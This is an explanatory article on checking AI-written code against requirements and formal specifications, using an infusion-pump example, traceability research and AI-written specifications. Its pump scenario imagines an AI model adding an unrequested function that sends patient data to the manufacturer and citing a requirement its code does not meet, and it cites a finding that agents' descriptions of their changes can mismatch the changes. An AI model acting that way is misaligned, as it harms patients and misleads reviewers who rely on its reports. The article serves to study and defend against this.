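# Verifying AI-generated software against requirements and formal specifications

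## From a requirement to running code

Software verification means checking a program against a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Programmers have mostly done this by running the program on examples and reading one another's code. A smaller community has tried to use mathematical proof, an approach called formal methods. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey preprint, traces the idea to a 1949 conference paper by Alan Turing, who wanted the person checking a routine to confirm its starting and final conditions, the assertions along the way, and that it stops. People adopted proof mainly for systems where a fault could kill someone or let an intruder in, since it usually took too much labour elsewhere.

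AI models now produce code faster than people can review it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code. Both figures are the companies' own. At such volumes, the people responsible for a program cannot assume that anyone has read it closely, so they need another reason to believe that it does what it should.

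### Verification and validation

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. Suppose a hospital wants one for pain relief and says it must not deliver more than 5 mL in any hour. This is a requirement, a statement of what should be true in the world when the software is in use. It concerns the drug and the patient, and it would mean the same if the pump had no software.

The invented example reflects a real hazard. *Toward the model based development of a GPCA reference implementation*, a set of slides on a generic pain pump (GPCA stands for generic patient-controlled analgesia), lists over-infusion as a hazard and too many requests for extra doses as a cause. The US regulator, the FDA, started a project on infusion pumps. Its *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes the project's goal as developing safety models and reference specifications that manufacturers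 can adapt to verify their own devices.

A program's only connection to the patient is the numbers it receives from a sensor and the commands it sends to a motor, so somebody has to restate the requirement in those terms. If they do so in a language with exact meaning, the result is a formal specification. A formal model, by contrast, is a mathematical description of the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. A model of a pump, for example, might have the states running, stopped and in alarm, with rules for each change. A proof is a chain of steps, each allowed by a fixed rule of logic, and a program can check them mechanically.

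Verification, in the strict sense, is checking that the software meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification captures what people want. Software can pass verification even when its specification is wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies "in any hour" using a counter that resets at the start of each clock hour. A pump able to run at 36 mL an hour could then give 5 mL just before two o'clock and another 5 mL just after, for a total of 10 mL in under 17 minutes. A correct proof would still show that the code met its specification.

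Careful requirements documents can also contain contradictions. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is a mock set of requirements, which the university published because manufacturers keep the real ones confidential. One passage requires the alarm for a patient-requested dose delivered too fast to sound after 10 seconds, while another allows a minute. For the same family of alarms, one line requires the pump to stop and another requires it to slow to a trickle. Code could meet either line, and a clinician must decide which one a patient needs because proofs about the code can't settle that.

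### The reference model

The standard way of keeping these things apart comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to determine and record what a system is for. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recounts how she and Michael Jackson began by puzzling over what requirements mean, published a first paper in 1992 and had a full framework by 1997. Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the framework in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). Zave says bluntly of the environment's place in requirements that "it is the only thing".

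The framework sorts statements by grammatical mood. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page with the 1997 definitions, defines an indicative statement as one that describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption is indicative and a requirement is optative. A specification is also optative, but a programmer must be able to implement it directly. The distinction matters in practice because a statement such as "No drug flows while the motor stands still" could be a fact about a valve or something people want the software to ensure. If each team assumes the other is responsible for it, neither will make it true.

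Five letters stand for the five things in play. For the pump they come out as follows, with illustrative numbers.

| | In general | For the pump |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | Domain assumptions: claims about the world outside the program | Over any hour the sensor's total is within 0.1 mL of the true volume. A running motor delivers at most 0.01 mL a second. It comes to rest within a second of a stop order and then delivers nothing. No drug reaches the patient by another route. |
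| **R** | Requirement | In any period of 60 minutes, at most 5 mL of drug enters the patient. |
| **S** | Specification: what the program must do at its interface | Once a second, add up the sensor readings of the last 3,600 seconds. If the total exceeds 4.88 mL, order the motor to stop, and keep it stopped until the total is back at 4.88 mL or below. |
| **P** | Program | The source code: a store of 3,600 readings, a running total, a comparison and an order to the motor. |
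| **M** | Machine: whatever executes the program | Compiler, processor, clock and motor port. The code runs as the language definition lays down, the loop comes round every second, and the order reaches the motor. |

Two obligations tie the letters together:

- W and S together entail R.
- P and M together entail S.

"Entail" means that the statement on the right is true in every possible situation where all the statements on the left are true. If both obligations hold, W, P and M together entail R, which is what the hospital cares about.

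For the pump, the step from W and S to R is a small sum. Take the last reading at which the total was still at or below 4.88 mL. The sensor may be 0.1 mL out, so the patient has had at most 4.98 mL in the past hour. Before the next reading the motor can add 0.01 mL, and if that reading brings a stop order, the motor can add another 0.01 mL while it comes to rest. That makes 5.00 mL, exactly the limit. The odd figure of 4.88 in the specification is there because of the sensor and the motor, and a programmer who "tidied" it to 5 would break the requirement without touching anything that looks like a fault. (The 0.1 mL is realistic: Kansas State University asks for flow measurement to within 0.1 mL an hour.)

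R does not specify what the pump should do at the limit. The specification above requires the motor to stop, while the Kansas State University pump drops to 1 mL an hour, a rate called KVO, for "keep vein open". That design would exceed the limit on the 5 mL pump, since 5 mL in ten minutes followed by fifty minutes at the KVO rate comes to more than 5.8 mL. R also permits a pump that never starts, which would stay within the limit but relieve no pain.

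W, P and M are enough to establish R without S, but S is useful because it mentions only the sensor reading and the motor order, which both sides can observe. Nurses and pump engineers can therefore check the step from S to R without knowing the code, and programmers can check the code against S without knowing about veins.

If W contradicts itself, W and S entail R for any S, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that, according to one page of W, the sensor reads within 0.1 mL of the true value, and according to another, copied from a different data sheet, it reads at least 0.2 mL low. No sensor can do both, so W and S would entail R even for an S that runs the motor all night, and a tool that checked only the entailment would report success. Somebody has to check separately that W is consistent.

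W can also be consistent but false. In September 1993 an airliner landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the system had not registered that the aircraft was on the ground. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, which is catastrophic in the air. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, the inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. P and M therefore entailed S, and the error was in what W assumed about landing.

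### Preconditions, postconditions and proof

The obligation that P and M entail S is where program proof does its work. The usual notation dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, joined a program to two assertions, one about the variables before it runs and one about them afterwards. If the first assertion (the precondition) is true at the start, the other (the postcondition) will be true at the end. People now call this a Hoare triple and usually write the two assertions in braces. Here is one for the pump's decision, where `request` is what the rest of the software wants the motor to do:

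```
{ total = sum of the last 3,600 readings }
if total > 4.88 then motor := off else motor := request
{ if the sum of the last 3,600 readings exceeds 4.88, then motor = off }
```

Hoare's rule for assignment works backwards. For a statement about `motor` to be true after `motor := off`, the same statement with `off` in place of `motor` must be true before. In the first branch this gives "if the sum exceeds 4.88, then off = off", which is true whatever the sum. The other branch gives "if the sum exceeds 4.88, then request = off". The program takes that branch only when `total` is at most 4.88, and by the precondition `total` equals the sum, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. These two formulas are called proof obligations, and proving both proves the triple.

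Without the precondition, the formula for the second branch is no longer provable, which corresponds to a real fault. If someone changes the battery and the program restarts with an empty store, `total` starts at zero and omits the drug that the patient received in the previous hour.

A triple describes a program's result only if the program finishes. Hoare's worked example divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. His twelve-line proof covers division by zero, even though the loop then runs forever, because the program never returns a wrong answer. If the pump's loop freezes with the motor running, the patient gets an overdose even though no triple has been violated. The once-a-second clause in S therefore needs its own argument about timing.

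The other limit on a proof is the arithmetic it assumes. Hoare set out three things a computer might do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can hold: fail to produce a result, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero. A proof that relies on one of these behaviours does not apply to a machine that does another. Suppose the pump keeps its total in units of 0.1 microlitre in a signed 16-bit variable, whose maximum is 32,767. The variable overflows at about 3.3 mL, which a proof over the ordinary integers would miss. On hardware that wraps signed numbers, the total then becomes negative, the comparison with the limit never succeeds, and the motor keeps running.

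### What each kind of check covers

Testing runs the program on chosen cases. Hoare observed that after a programmer has found a reasonably wide variety of cases that work, "he believes that it will always work". For the pump, each case is a history of 3,600 readings. Even if each reading could take only two values, there would be more than 10^1083 possible histories. A test suite that always starts from a freshly booted pump will never trigger the battery fault. Unlike a proof, a trial with the finished pump and a measuring cylinder exercises the real compiler, motor and sensor, so it can expose errors in W and M, which a proof assumes are correct.

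Model checking is an automatic search through every state that a formal model can reach. The model has to be small enough to search, which usually means leaving things out. A pump model that divides the hour into six slots and allows each slot 0 to 5 whole millilitres has 6^6, or 46,656, combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. If some sequence of steps leads to an overdose in the model, the tool prints the sequence. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* describes translating the FDA's reference pump model into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, in a tool called UPPAAL, and verifying its safety properties against the FDA's generic safety requirements before moving on to the implementation. Model checking covers the model completely, but it does not show that the program behaves like the model. A six-slot model also would not show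 what happens in an hour that begins in the middle of a slot.

Automatic proof works on the code itself. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions, plus an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. For the pump, a natural invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the stored readings. A tool turns these into proof obligations and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make an obligation false. If the solver proves that there are none, the result covers all of those 10^1083 histories. The solver may also find a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer, which can happen when the code is correct but the invariant is too weak.

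In interactive proof, a person, or now an AI model, writes the argument in a proof assistant, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. This method can prove statements that solvers handle badly, such as the whole argument from W and S to R in continuous time, with no rounding to seconds. It has also been the most expensive option. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* ranks writing a formal specification without any proof as the most cost-effective use of formal methods, and calls machine-checked theorem proving potentially "very expensive and hard". AI models that write proofs could change that ranking, but their proofs would still be about S and an idealised M.

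### The argument in five premises

To conclude that a requirement holds when AI-written software is in use, it is enough to establish five premises.

1. **Each requirement is linked to a specification clause and to code.** Engineers call these recorded claims trace links. If the 5 mL limit never became a clause, every clause could have its proof and the limit would still be missing.
2. **The clause means what the requirement means.** The counter that resets on the hour fails here. So does any clause that depends on domain assumptions nobody has written down.
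3. **The code satisfies the clause.** This is the business of triples, solvers and proof assistants.
4. **The checker, the compiler and the machine behave as the proof assumes.** Together they make up most of what specialists call the trusted base. The total that wraps at 32,767 fails here if the proof used ordinary integers.
5. **The domain assumptions hold.** The sensor is as accurate as its data sheet, and no drug gets past a motor that is standing still.

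The five premises are jointly sufficient, but none is strictly necessary. Plenty of software does what people need although nobody has established any of them, and a pump with a faulty limit harms no one until a patient presses the button often enough. A failed premise removes the reason for confidence in the software.

The premises also require different kinds of evidence. A machine can check premise 3, and it need not matter whether a person or a model wrote the code, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on its author. Premise 5 requires measurements on a real pump. Logic can handle part of premise 2 once someone has written W and R in a formal language, but somebody still has to judge whether the formula matches the hospital's wish, which started out as a sentence in English.

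## Linking AI-written code to requirements

Premise 1 requires keeping trace links, a practice engineers call traceability. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (Panda, 2026) takes the usual definition from a 1994 paper by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, who defined traceability as the ability to follow a requirement's life both forwards and backwards. Forwards means from the requirement to its code and tests, as when a hospital engineer asks which part of the program keeps the patient under 5 mL an hour. Backwards means from the code to the reason for it, which a programmer who finds the number 4.88 needs to know before rounding it up.

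The traditional record of these links is a traceability matrix, a table showing which code, tests and other items correspond to each requirement. It usually sits in a spreadsheet or a requirements tool, separate from the code. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) points out that a developer can therefore delete a function that implements a requirement and get no warning. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices require such records, but maintaining them by hand is expensive. In a study of 55 practitioners that Schlathölter cites, 80% named cost as the main barrier.

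Coding agents widen the gap between requirements and code. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that AI-written code typically comes without links to requirements. They also cite evidence that agents' descriptions of their proposed changes do not always match the changes.

### A matrix for the pump

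Suppose the infusion pump has three numbered requirements:

- **REQ-1:** In any period of 60 minutes, at most 5 mL of drug enters the patient.
- **REQ-2:** An alarm sounds within 10 seconds of a blockage in the tube.
- **REQ-3:** The patient never receives two extra doses less than 10 minutes apart.

An AI model has written four functions. `limit_motor` stops the motor when the last hour's total exceeds 4.88 mL. `check_pressure` sounds the alarm when the pressure in the tube stays high. `note_request` stores the time of each press of the dose button, but no other code reads those times. `send_usage` sends the patient's dose history to the manufacturer. The model put a requirement number in a comment above each of `limit_motor` and `note_request`, but put nothing above the other two functions.

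| | `limit_motor` | `check_pressure` | `note_request` | `send_usage` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **REQ-1** | declared and true | | | |
| **REQ-2** | | true but not declared | | |
| **REQ-3** | | | declared but false | |

A reviewer relying only on the model's comments finds two functions without a requirement. She can't tell from the comments that one is the blockage alarm and the other leaks patient data. If she deletes every function that lacks a requirement, she removes the alarm too. REQ-3 also looks finished, although the pump will give a second dose a minute after the first.

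The comments are declared links, in which whoever wrote the code states what it is for. An inferred link is made later, when a person or a program compares a requirement with existing code and concludes that they belong together. Neither involves running the code or proving anything about it. To provide evidence of how the code behaves, somebody has to attach a test or a proof to the link, such as a test that presses the dose button twice within a minute and checks that only one dose follows. The link's evidence about the pump's behaviour is then only what that test provides.

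### Recovering links afterwards

Most research on the subject tries to infer links for code that already exists, which is hard because few of the possible links are true. iTrust, a healthcare system commonly used as a benchmark, has 131 use cases (requirements that describe what a user does) and 226 code files in the version that Banerjee and colleagues used. Of the 29,606 possible pairs, 286 are true links.

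Precision is the share of a method's proposed links that are true, and recall is the share of all true links that the method proposes. The F1 score combines the two with equal weight, while the F2 score, 5PR / (4P + R) for precision P and recall R, gives more weight to recall. Researchers in this field often prefer F2 because an analyst can reject a false link by looking at it, but may have to search all the pairs again to find a missed one.

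The standard method works in two steps. First, a program converts every requirement and every file into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and keeps the 20 files closest to each requirement. A language model then judges whether each remaining pair is linked. The model never sees files outside the 20, so any true links to them are missed. Banerjee and colleagues found that the 20 candidates included 80.5% of the true links in eTour, a tourism system, but only 53.1% in iTrust and 44.8% in Dronology, which controls drones.

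Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *R2Code*, keep the selection step and make the judgement more structured. Their method runs as follows:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each code unit, which the program stores and reuses.
2. The program estimates how complex the requirement is, and retrieves up to three times as many candidates for a complex one as for a simple one. It drops candidates whose summaries share too few words with the requirement.
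3. The model splits the requirement into intent, actions, conditions and outputs. It splits the code into purpose, control flow, changes to variables and return values.
4. The model scores each of the four matching pairs from 0 to 1, once from requirement to code and once from code to requirement. A weighted average of the two directions gives a first score.
5. The model writes an explanation of the supposed link. A further prompt asks whether the explanation is consistent with the requirement, and the program moves the score up or down accordingly.
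6. Pairs above a threshold become links.

R2Code, using the DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus model, reached a precision of 0.756 and a recall of 0.705 on iTrust. Its F1 score was 0.730, compared with 0.695 for ordinary retrieval plus a language model and 0.616 for BM25, an older method based on shared words. On four other datasets, one in C# and three in Java, its F1 score was between 0.71 and 0.76.

Step 5 can reinforce a false link because its prompt compares the explanation with the requirement and leaves out the code. If the model wrongly explains that `note_request` "enforces the interval between doses", the explanation agrees with REQ-3 and the false link gains confidence. The step did help on iTrust, where true pairs scored much higher than false ones in a sample of 500 each. The published figures for R2Code on iTrust are inconsistent. The cost table lists 1,156 correct links, which is every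 true link in the dataset, but a recall of 0.705 would mean about 815.

Banerjee and colleagues dropped the selection step because GPT-5 can read all of a small system's code at once. In their simplest version, one agent receives a requirement and the whole codebase, and is instructed to prefer false links over missed ones. Another version adds a critic that flags doubtful links and an author that revises the list. In the debate version, one agent argues for links and another argues against them. Each then reviews the other's list, and a judge decides. The table gives averages over eTour, iTrust and Dronology.

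| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of 20 files, then GPT-5 on each pair | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| One agent, whole codebase, prompt favouring recall | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| The same, plus critic and author | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate, prompt favouring recall | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |

Giving the model the whole codebase clearly helps recall. The three best F2 scores are too close to rank on three datasets, and none of them would spare a reviewer much work. On iTrust, the debate with the recall prompt proposed 1,513 links, of which 227 were true, and it still missed 59. (R2Code's much better precision on iTrust is not comparable, because Wang and colleagues count 335 requirements and 1,818 code units in it.)

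The agents often missed code that does a small part of a job under another name. One iTrust use case lets a clinician view a lab procedure together with the patient's name. The procedure's record holds only an identification number, so a separate class has to look up the name, and that class's documentation never mentions lab procedures. Six files belong to this use case. A single agent with the cautious prompt found one of them, while the debate with the recall prompt found four but also returned twelve wrong ones. Results were worse for broad requirements. A Dronology requirement that every waypoint have a longitude, latitude and altitude touches 76 classes, and the cautious single agent found two.

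False links often came from misleading names and comments. The name of the eTour file `Tourist.java` suggests that it holds tourist data, but the file only draws a form on the screen. Much of eTour's documentation is poorly translated from Italian, and one mistranslated comment reverses the condition under which a function returns no value. A method that infers what code does from comments will inherit such errors. This is a concern for AI-written code because the same model writes the code and its comments. If the model writes "enforces the dose interval" above `note_request`, which doesn't enforce it, the comment is false evidence for any model that later tries to recover the links. The benchmarks are older projects, so they don't show how often this would happen.

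Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) found in *TraceLLM* that the wording of the question also matters. They tested eight language models from 2024 on tracing requirements and use cases to design documents, tests, diagrams and regulations, but not to code. When they asked GPT-4o mini whether a requirement for a NASA instrument and a piece of its design were "linked", it tended to answer yes if the two were related in any way. They changed the question to whether the design element "fulfils" the requirement, but the model still wrongly answered yes for one pair. The requirement was for software to fill a ring buffer (a fixed-size store that reuses its space in a circle) with data for other programs to collect, while the design element only described how a ring buffer works.

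The same mistake is easy to make with the pump's `note_request`, which handles dose requests and their times but enforces nothing. When Alturayeif and colleagues added the word "directly" to the question, precision rose from 0.38 to 0.49 and recall stayed at 0.56. With a later prompt that kept the word, the small model Llama 3.1 8B rejected nearly every pair, and its recall fell to 0.06. Prompts with two well-chosen worked examples gave the best results, with an F2 of 0.68 on the NASA data and 0.83 for links from use cases to tests. Links to tests are especially useful because somebody can run the tests.

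### Making links while writing the code

Schlathölter's objection to recovery is that it repairs links only after they have broken. ReqToCode puts the requirements into the code instead. A generator reads them from the company's requirements tool and writes one code element for each, such as a named constant. Programmers and AI models then refer to that element in their functions and tests. In illustrative notation, the difference from an ordinary comment looks like this:

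```
// REQ-3                              comment: the compiler skips it
@Implements(PumpRequirements.REQ_3)   reference: the compiler must find REQ_3
```

If the hospital withdraws REQ-3, the generator first marks the constant as deprecated, so every use of it produces a warning. After a grace period, the generator deletes the constant, and any remaining reference stops the build. The same arrangement can show when a requirement has changed but its code has not, by comparing the requirement's last-modified date with the code's history.

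The build fails when code refers to a requirement that no longer exists. It does not fail when a function has no reference or refers to the wrong requirement, because the code is still valid. A separate coverage report can list the requirements that no code refers to. Schlathölter illustrates the design with a generic example and reports no experiment, so there are no figures for how reliably AI models would insert the right references.

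Other researchers want to change the code-writing model itself. Schlathölter describes a 2025 proposal by Wang, Xi and colleagues (a different group from R2Code's) to make traceability a goal of code generation. It combines prompts that present requirements in a fixed structure, fine-tuning that takes metadata into account, and validation that uses retrieved material. Such a model could cite ReqToCode's constants.

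Panda tested a scheme called traceSDD, in which a model must end every non-trivial line of code with a comment citing a requirement by number, such as REQ-003.1.2. A script then finds orphans, which are numbers cited in the code that do not exist in the specification. Panda compared traceSDD with the same specification without citations, and with two existing tools, Spec Kit and OpenSpec, neither of which puts citations in the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 Python programs and GLM-5-turbo wrote 50, each three times under each of the four conditions, for a total of 840 implementations.

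Panda then planted code that no requirement covered: extra functions, unneeded imports, and decorators, which are annotations that change how a function behaves. The planted lines cited invented requirement numbers such as REQ-099.1.1. The script caught 86.4% of the additions in the Claude study and 88.0% in the GLM study, and raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered programs. Under the other three conditions, the detection rate was necessarily zero because there were no citations to scan.

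These results are weaker than they look because the script searches for invented requirement numbers, which are exactly what Panda planted. Most of what the script missed was code with no citation, so Panda recommends a further check for uncited lines. The absence of false alarms also shows that neither model cited a nonexistent requirement in ordinary work. A model that adds unrequested code on its own may well cite a real requirement nearby, and the experiment did not include that case.

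Citations also made a model's programs less similar from one session to the next. On Panda's scale from 0 to 1, similarity fell from 0.745 without citations to 0.535 with them for Claude, and from 0.644 to 0.510 for GLM. Panda attributes this to the many places where a citation could go, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the citations are comments and the measurement strips comments out. Every program passed its functional tests with or without citations.

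For the pump's three faults, the methods compare as follows. The last row is an ordinary test of each requirement.

| | Missing link: `check_pressure` | Unrequested code: `send_usage` | False link: `note_request` |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovery by a language model** | Probably proposes the link to REQ-2 | Leaves the function unlinked, if no false link appears | Only if the model rejects the pair despite the shared vocabulary |
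| **ReqToCode** | Build succeeds; the coverage report lists REQ-2 as unreferenced | Not detected, unless the function refers to a requirement that does not exist | Not detected |
| **traceSDD's orphan check** | Not detected; a check for uncited lines would flag it | Not detected, unless the function cites an invented number | Not detected |
| **Test of each requirement** | Alarm passes; the link stays missing | Not detected | Detected: two presses a minute apart give two doses |

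### Whether complete links show that requirements are met

Suppose the company now repairs the record by linking `check_pressure` to REQ-2 and removing `send_usage`. REQ-3 still fails, even though every requirement now has code and every function has a requirement, so the company cannot accurately tell the hospital that the pump meets its requirements.

A link between code and a requirement doesn't establish that the code does what the requirement asks. Even a perfect method for recovering links wouldn't establish this, because Wang and colleagues count a link as true if the code implements the requirement fully or partially. All 76 of Dronology's waypoint classes have true links to the waypoint requirement, and those links would stay true if one of the classes mixed up latitude and longitude. If the model that wrote the code also wrote the citation, the citation adds little evidence that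 the code is correct, because a single misreading can produce both. For example, a model that misreads REQ-3 as "record when the patient asks for a dose" will write `note_request` and cite REQ-3.

The link saves the reviewer a search through the program, but she still has to read the code and test it. She can go straight from REQ-3 to `note_request`, read a few lines and see that nothing compares the times. She can also write the test with two presses a minute apart. She will have to decide whether the 10 minutes run from the start or the end of a dose, a question that a formal clause would settle if the link pointed to one.

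Tests also have a gap. The code that Panda planted passed every functional test, because tests check for behaviour that someone wanted and an extra function need not disturb it. A proof that `limit_motor` stops the motor at the right moment would also succeed with `send_usage` in the same program, as long as the two did not interfere. Of all these checks, only tracing backwards checks whether each piece of code has a reason to be there, which matters a good deal for a device that holds patient data.

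Using links between code and requirements still takes judgement. Code that manages memory or writes logs often supports many requirements without belonging to any one of them, so a missing link is only a reason to ask why a function is there. Requiring every line to cite a requirement could also hide unrequested code. A model that has to supply a number for `send_usage` might pick REQ-1 because the function handles dose volumes, and that false link would make the unrequested function look justified.

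Links also show what a change affects. If the hospital lowers the limit from 5 mL to 4 mL, the link from REQ-1 leads to `limit_motor`, where 4.88 has to become 3.88. Schlathölter cites a study by Mäder and Egyed in which developers with up-to-date links did maintenance work faster and more correctly, and warns that outdated links mislead. An ordinary matrix leaves out changes to domain assumptions. If the manufacturer switches to a sensor that is accurate only to 0.2 mL, the threshold has to fall from 4.88 to 4.78 although no requirement has changed, so the number needs a link to the assumption about the sensor as well as to REQ-1.

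## Turning requirements into formal specifications

A trace link can lead a reviewer from REQ-1 to `limit_motor`. It would be more useful if it also led to a formal clause, because a machine can check code against a clause. Somebody has to write that clause, and premise 2 of the argument is that the clause has the same meaning as the requirement.

No proof can establish that premise completely. A proof can show that W and S entail the formula R, but R is a translation of the hospital's English sentence. Proving that translation accurate would require another formal version of the sentence, which people could doubt for the same reason, so a person eventually has to judge whether the formula matches the sentence.

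*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's intent as the set of all programs she would accept. She can't list them, and if she doesn't know the programming language, she can't tell whether a given program is in the set. There may be no algorithm that can decide this either. A computer has only her description to work from, and descriptions are usually incomplete.

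A requirement written in plain language can have two meanings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps a single 2 and returns [1, 2, 3, 4], while another removes every number that appears more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Each reading can be formalized exactly, and a program could be proved correct against either one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make proofs routine and concludes that the hard part will then be defining the specification correctly.

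### Weak and overly strong specifications

Let I be the set of behaviours that people intend, and F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is faithful if the two sets are equal. It can go wrong in two ways:

- It is **weak** if F contains a behaviour outside I. A program can then pass verification and do something nobody wants.
- It is **overly strong** if I contains a behaviour outside F. A program can then do exactly what people want and fail verification.

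(The literature also uses the words "sound" and "complete" here, but not consistently. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification sound if it allows nothing unwanted, whereas Lahiri calls it sound if it rejects nothing correct.)

A behaviour of the pump is a record of when the patient asked for the drug and how much the pump delivered at each moment. Write V(a, b) for the volume delivered between times a and b. The requirement and the mistaken clock-hour version are then:

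```
R:  for every time t,        V(t, t + 60 min) ≤ 5 mL
C:  for every whole hour h,  V(h, h + 60 min) ≤ 5 mL
```

C allows everything that R allows, because R applies at every time, including every whole hour. But C also allows doses that R forbids. For example, a patient could get 5 mL at 9:59 and another 5 mL at 10:01, or 10 mL in two minutes, because the doses fall in different clock hours. C never allows more than 10 mL in any 60 minutes, since a 60-minute period overlaps at most two clock hours. The motor described earlier is too slow to deliver 5 mL that quickly, but C does not limit the motor's speed, so a proof that the software satisfies C would remain valid if the manufacturer fitted a faster motor.

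The formula R rules out this overdose but still permits a pump that never starts. R exactly translates the hospital's sentence, which leaves out pain relief, so even a careful comparison of the two would not reveal the problem.

One repair is to add a clause requiring the pump to deliver 1 mL within a minute of each press of the dose button, but only when the dose would keep the last hour's total within 5 mL. Without that condition, if a patient pressed every ten minutes, the sixth press would bring the hour's total to 6 mL, and no pump could satisfy both this clause and the 5 mL limit. The clause also needs an exception for presses that come too soon after the previous dose, or it will conflict with REQ-3.

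The table compares C and R with a third candidate, a limit of 5 mL in any 24 hours.

| What the pump does | Do people want it? | C: clock hour | R: any 60 minutes | Any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mL at 9:00 and 1 mL at 9:30, both on request | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 5 mL at 9:59 and 5 mL at 10:01 | No | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 mL at 9:00 and 3 mL at 15:00, both on request | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
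| Nothing, although the patient keeps asking | No | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The 24-hour limit is both weak and overly strong. It rejects a reasonable day's treatment and still allows a pump that never runs.

Preconditions need separate attention because a stricter precondition leaves fewer inputs that the program must handle correctly. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeated numbers, such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program verified under that precondition could return anything for such a list. Another faulty precondition checks only the list's length, so it admits unsorted lists. An ordinary binary search would then fail verification because it relies on the order, even though it meets the requirement.

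### How AI models write specifications

Autoformalization is the translation of natural language into a formal language by an AI model. Lahiri prefers to describe a broader task, intent formalization, because a user's request is rarely complete enough to justify a full translation. A few tests aimed at the likely misunderstandings may be enough. Assertions that run with the program specify more than tests, and logical contracts, which a verifier must prove for every input, specify more still. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a tool can generate the code from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which uses AI agents to turn the prose of internet standards into specifications of data formats. It has produced verified parsers for 20 of these formats.

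Earlier work focused on assertions. Lahiri describes a 2024 study with Endres, Fakhoury and Chakraborty in which language models wrote postconditions from plain-language descriptions. The researchers tested them on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from running programs.

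Models still seem to handle short, local statements more easily than whole contracts. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, surveys the tools available by 2025. AssertLLM, which writes assertions for hardware designs, got 89% of them right. SpecGen, which writes specifications for whole programs, succeeded on 279 of 384 programs (73%). The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking, but Beg and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. They also report that specifications that looked right to a reader often failed in the verifier.

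Newer systems let a model revise its work. In Agarwal and colleagues' system, an agent receives a problem in English, some examples, documentation, and an empty precondition and postcondition to fill in for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. It writes a draft, runs the verifier on the sample cases, reads the errors and tries again. This removes malformed formulas and any that get a sample case wrong. A formula such as C could easily pass, because it is well formed and gives the right answer on most ordinary days.

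### Trying examples and broken programs

The simplest way to check a specification, even before any pump software exists, is to test it against known examples. A nurse can list acceptable and unacceptable pump deliveries, and a program can check whether the specification classifies each one correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A Verus specification is a logical formula and normally can't run, so they extended a Verus feature that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust functions. They then tested whether the precondition accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones, and whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Some tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's solutions.

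The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models managed 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems they could solve correctly in code. Measured success fell steadily as the researchers added tests, and the hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed, so Gemini's true share of faithful specifications is probably below 77.8%.

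Examples work only if someone has thought of the right ones. C and R give identical results if every example in the pump's list fits inside a single clock hour, and the pump that never runs also passes if every bad example is an overdose.

Instead of inventing bad examples, people can make them by breaking good ones. Lahiri describes a method that starts from a test with an input and its correct output, changes the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the result. The share of altered outputs that it rejects is a measure of its strength. Lahiri tried this on a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements common to two lists. In outline, it had two clauses:

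```
every element of the result is in both lists
no element appears twice in the result
```

The empty list satisfies both clauses of this specification for any two inputs, just as a motionless pump satisfies R, but expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". Changing "every element of the result is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes the specification. The same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the reviewers had missed.

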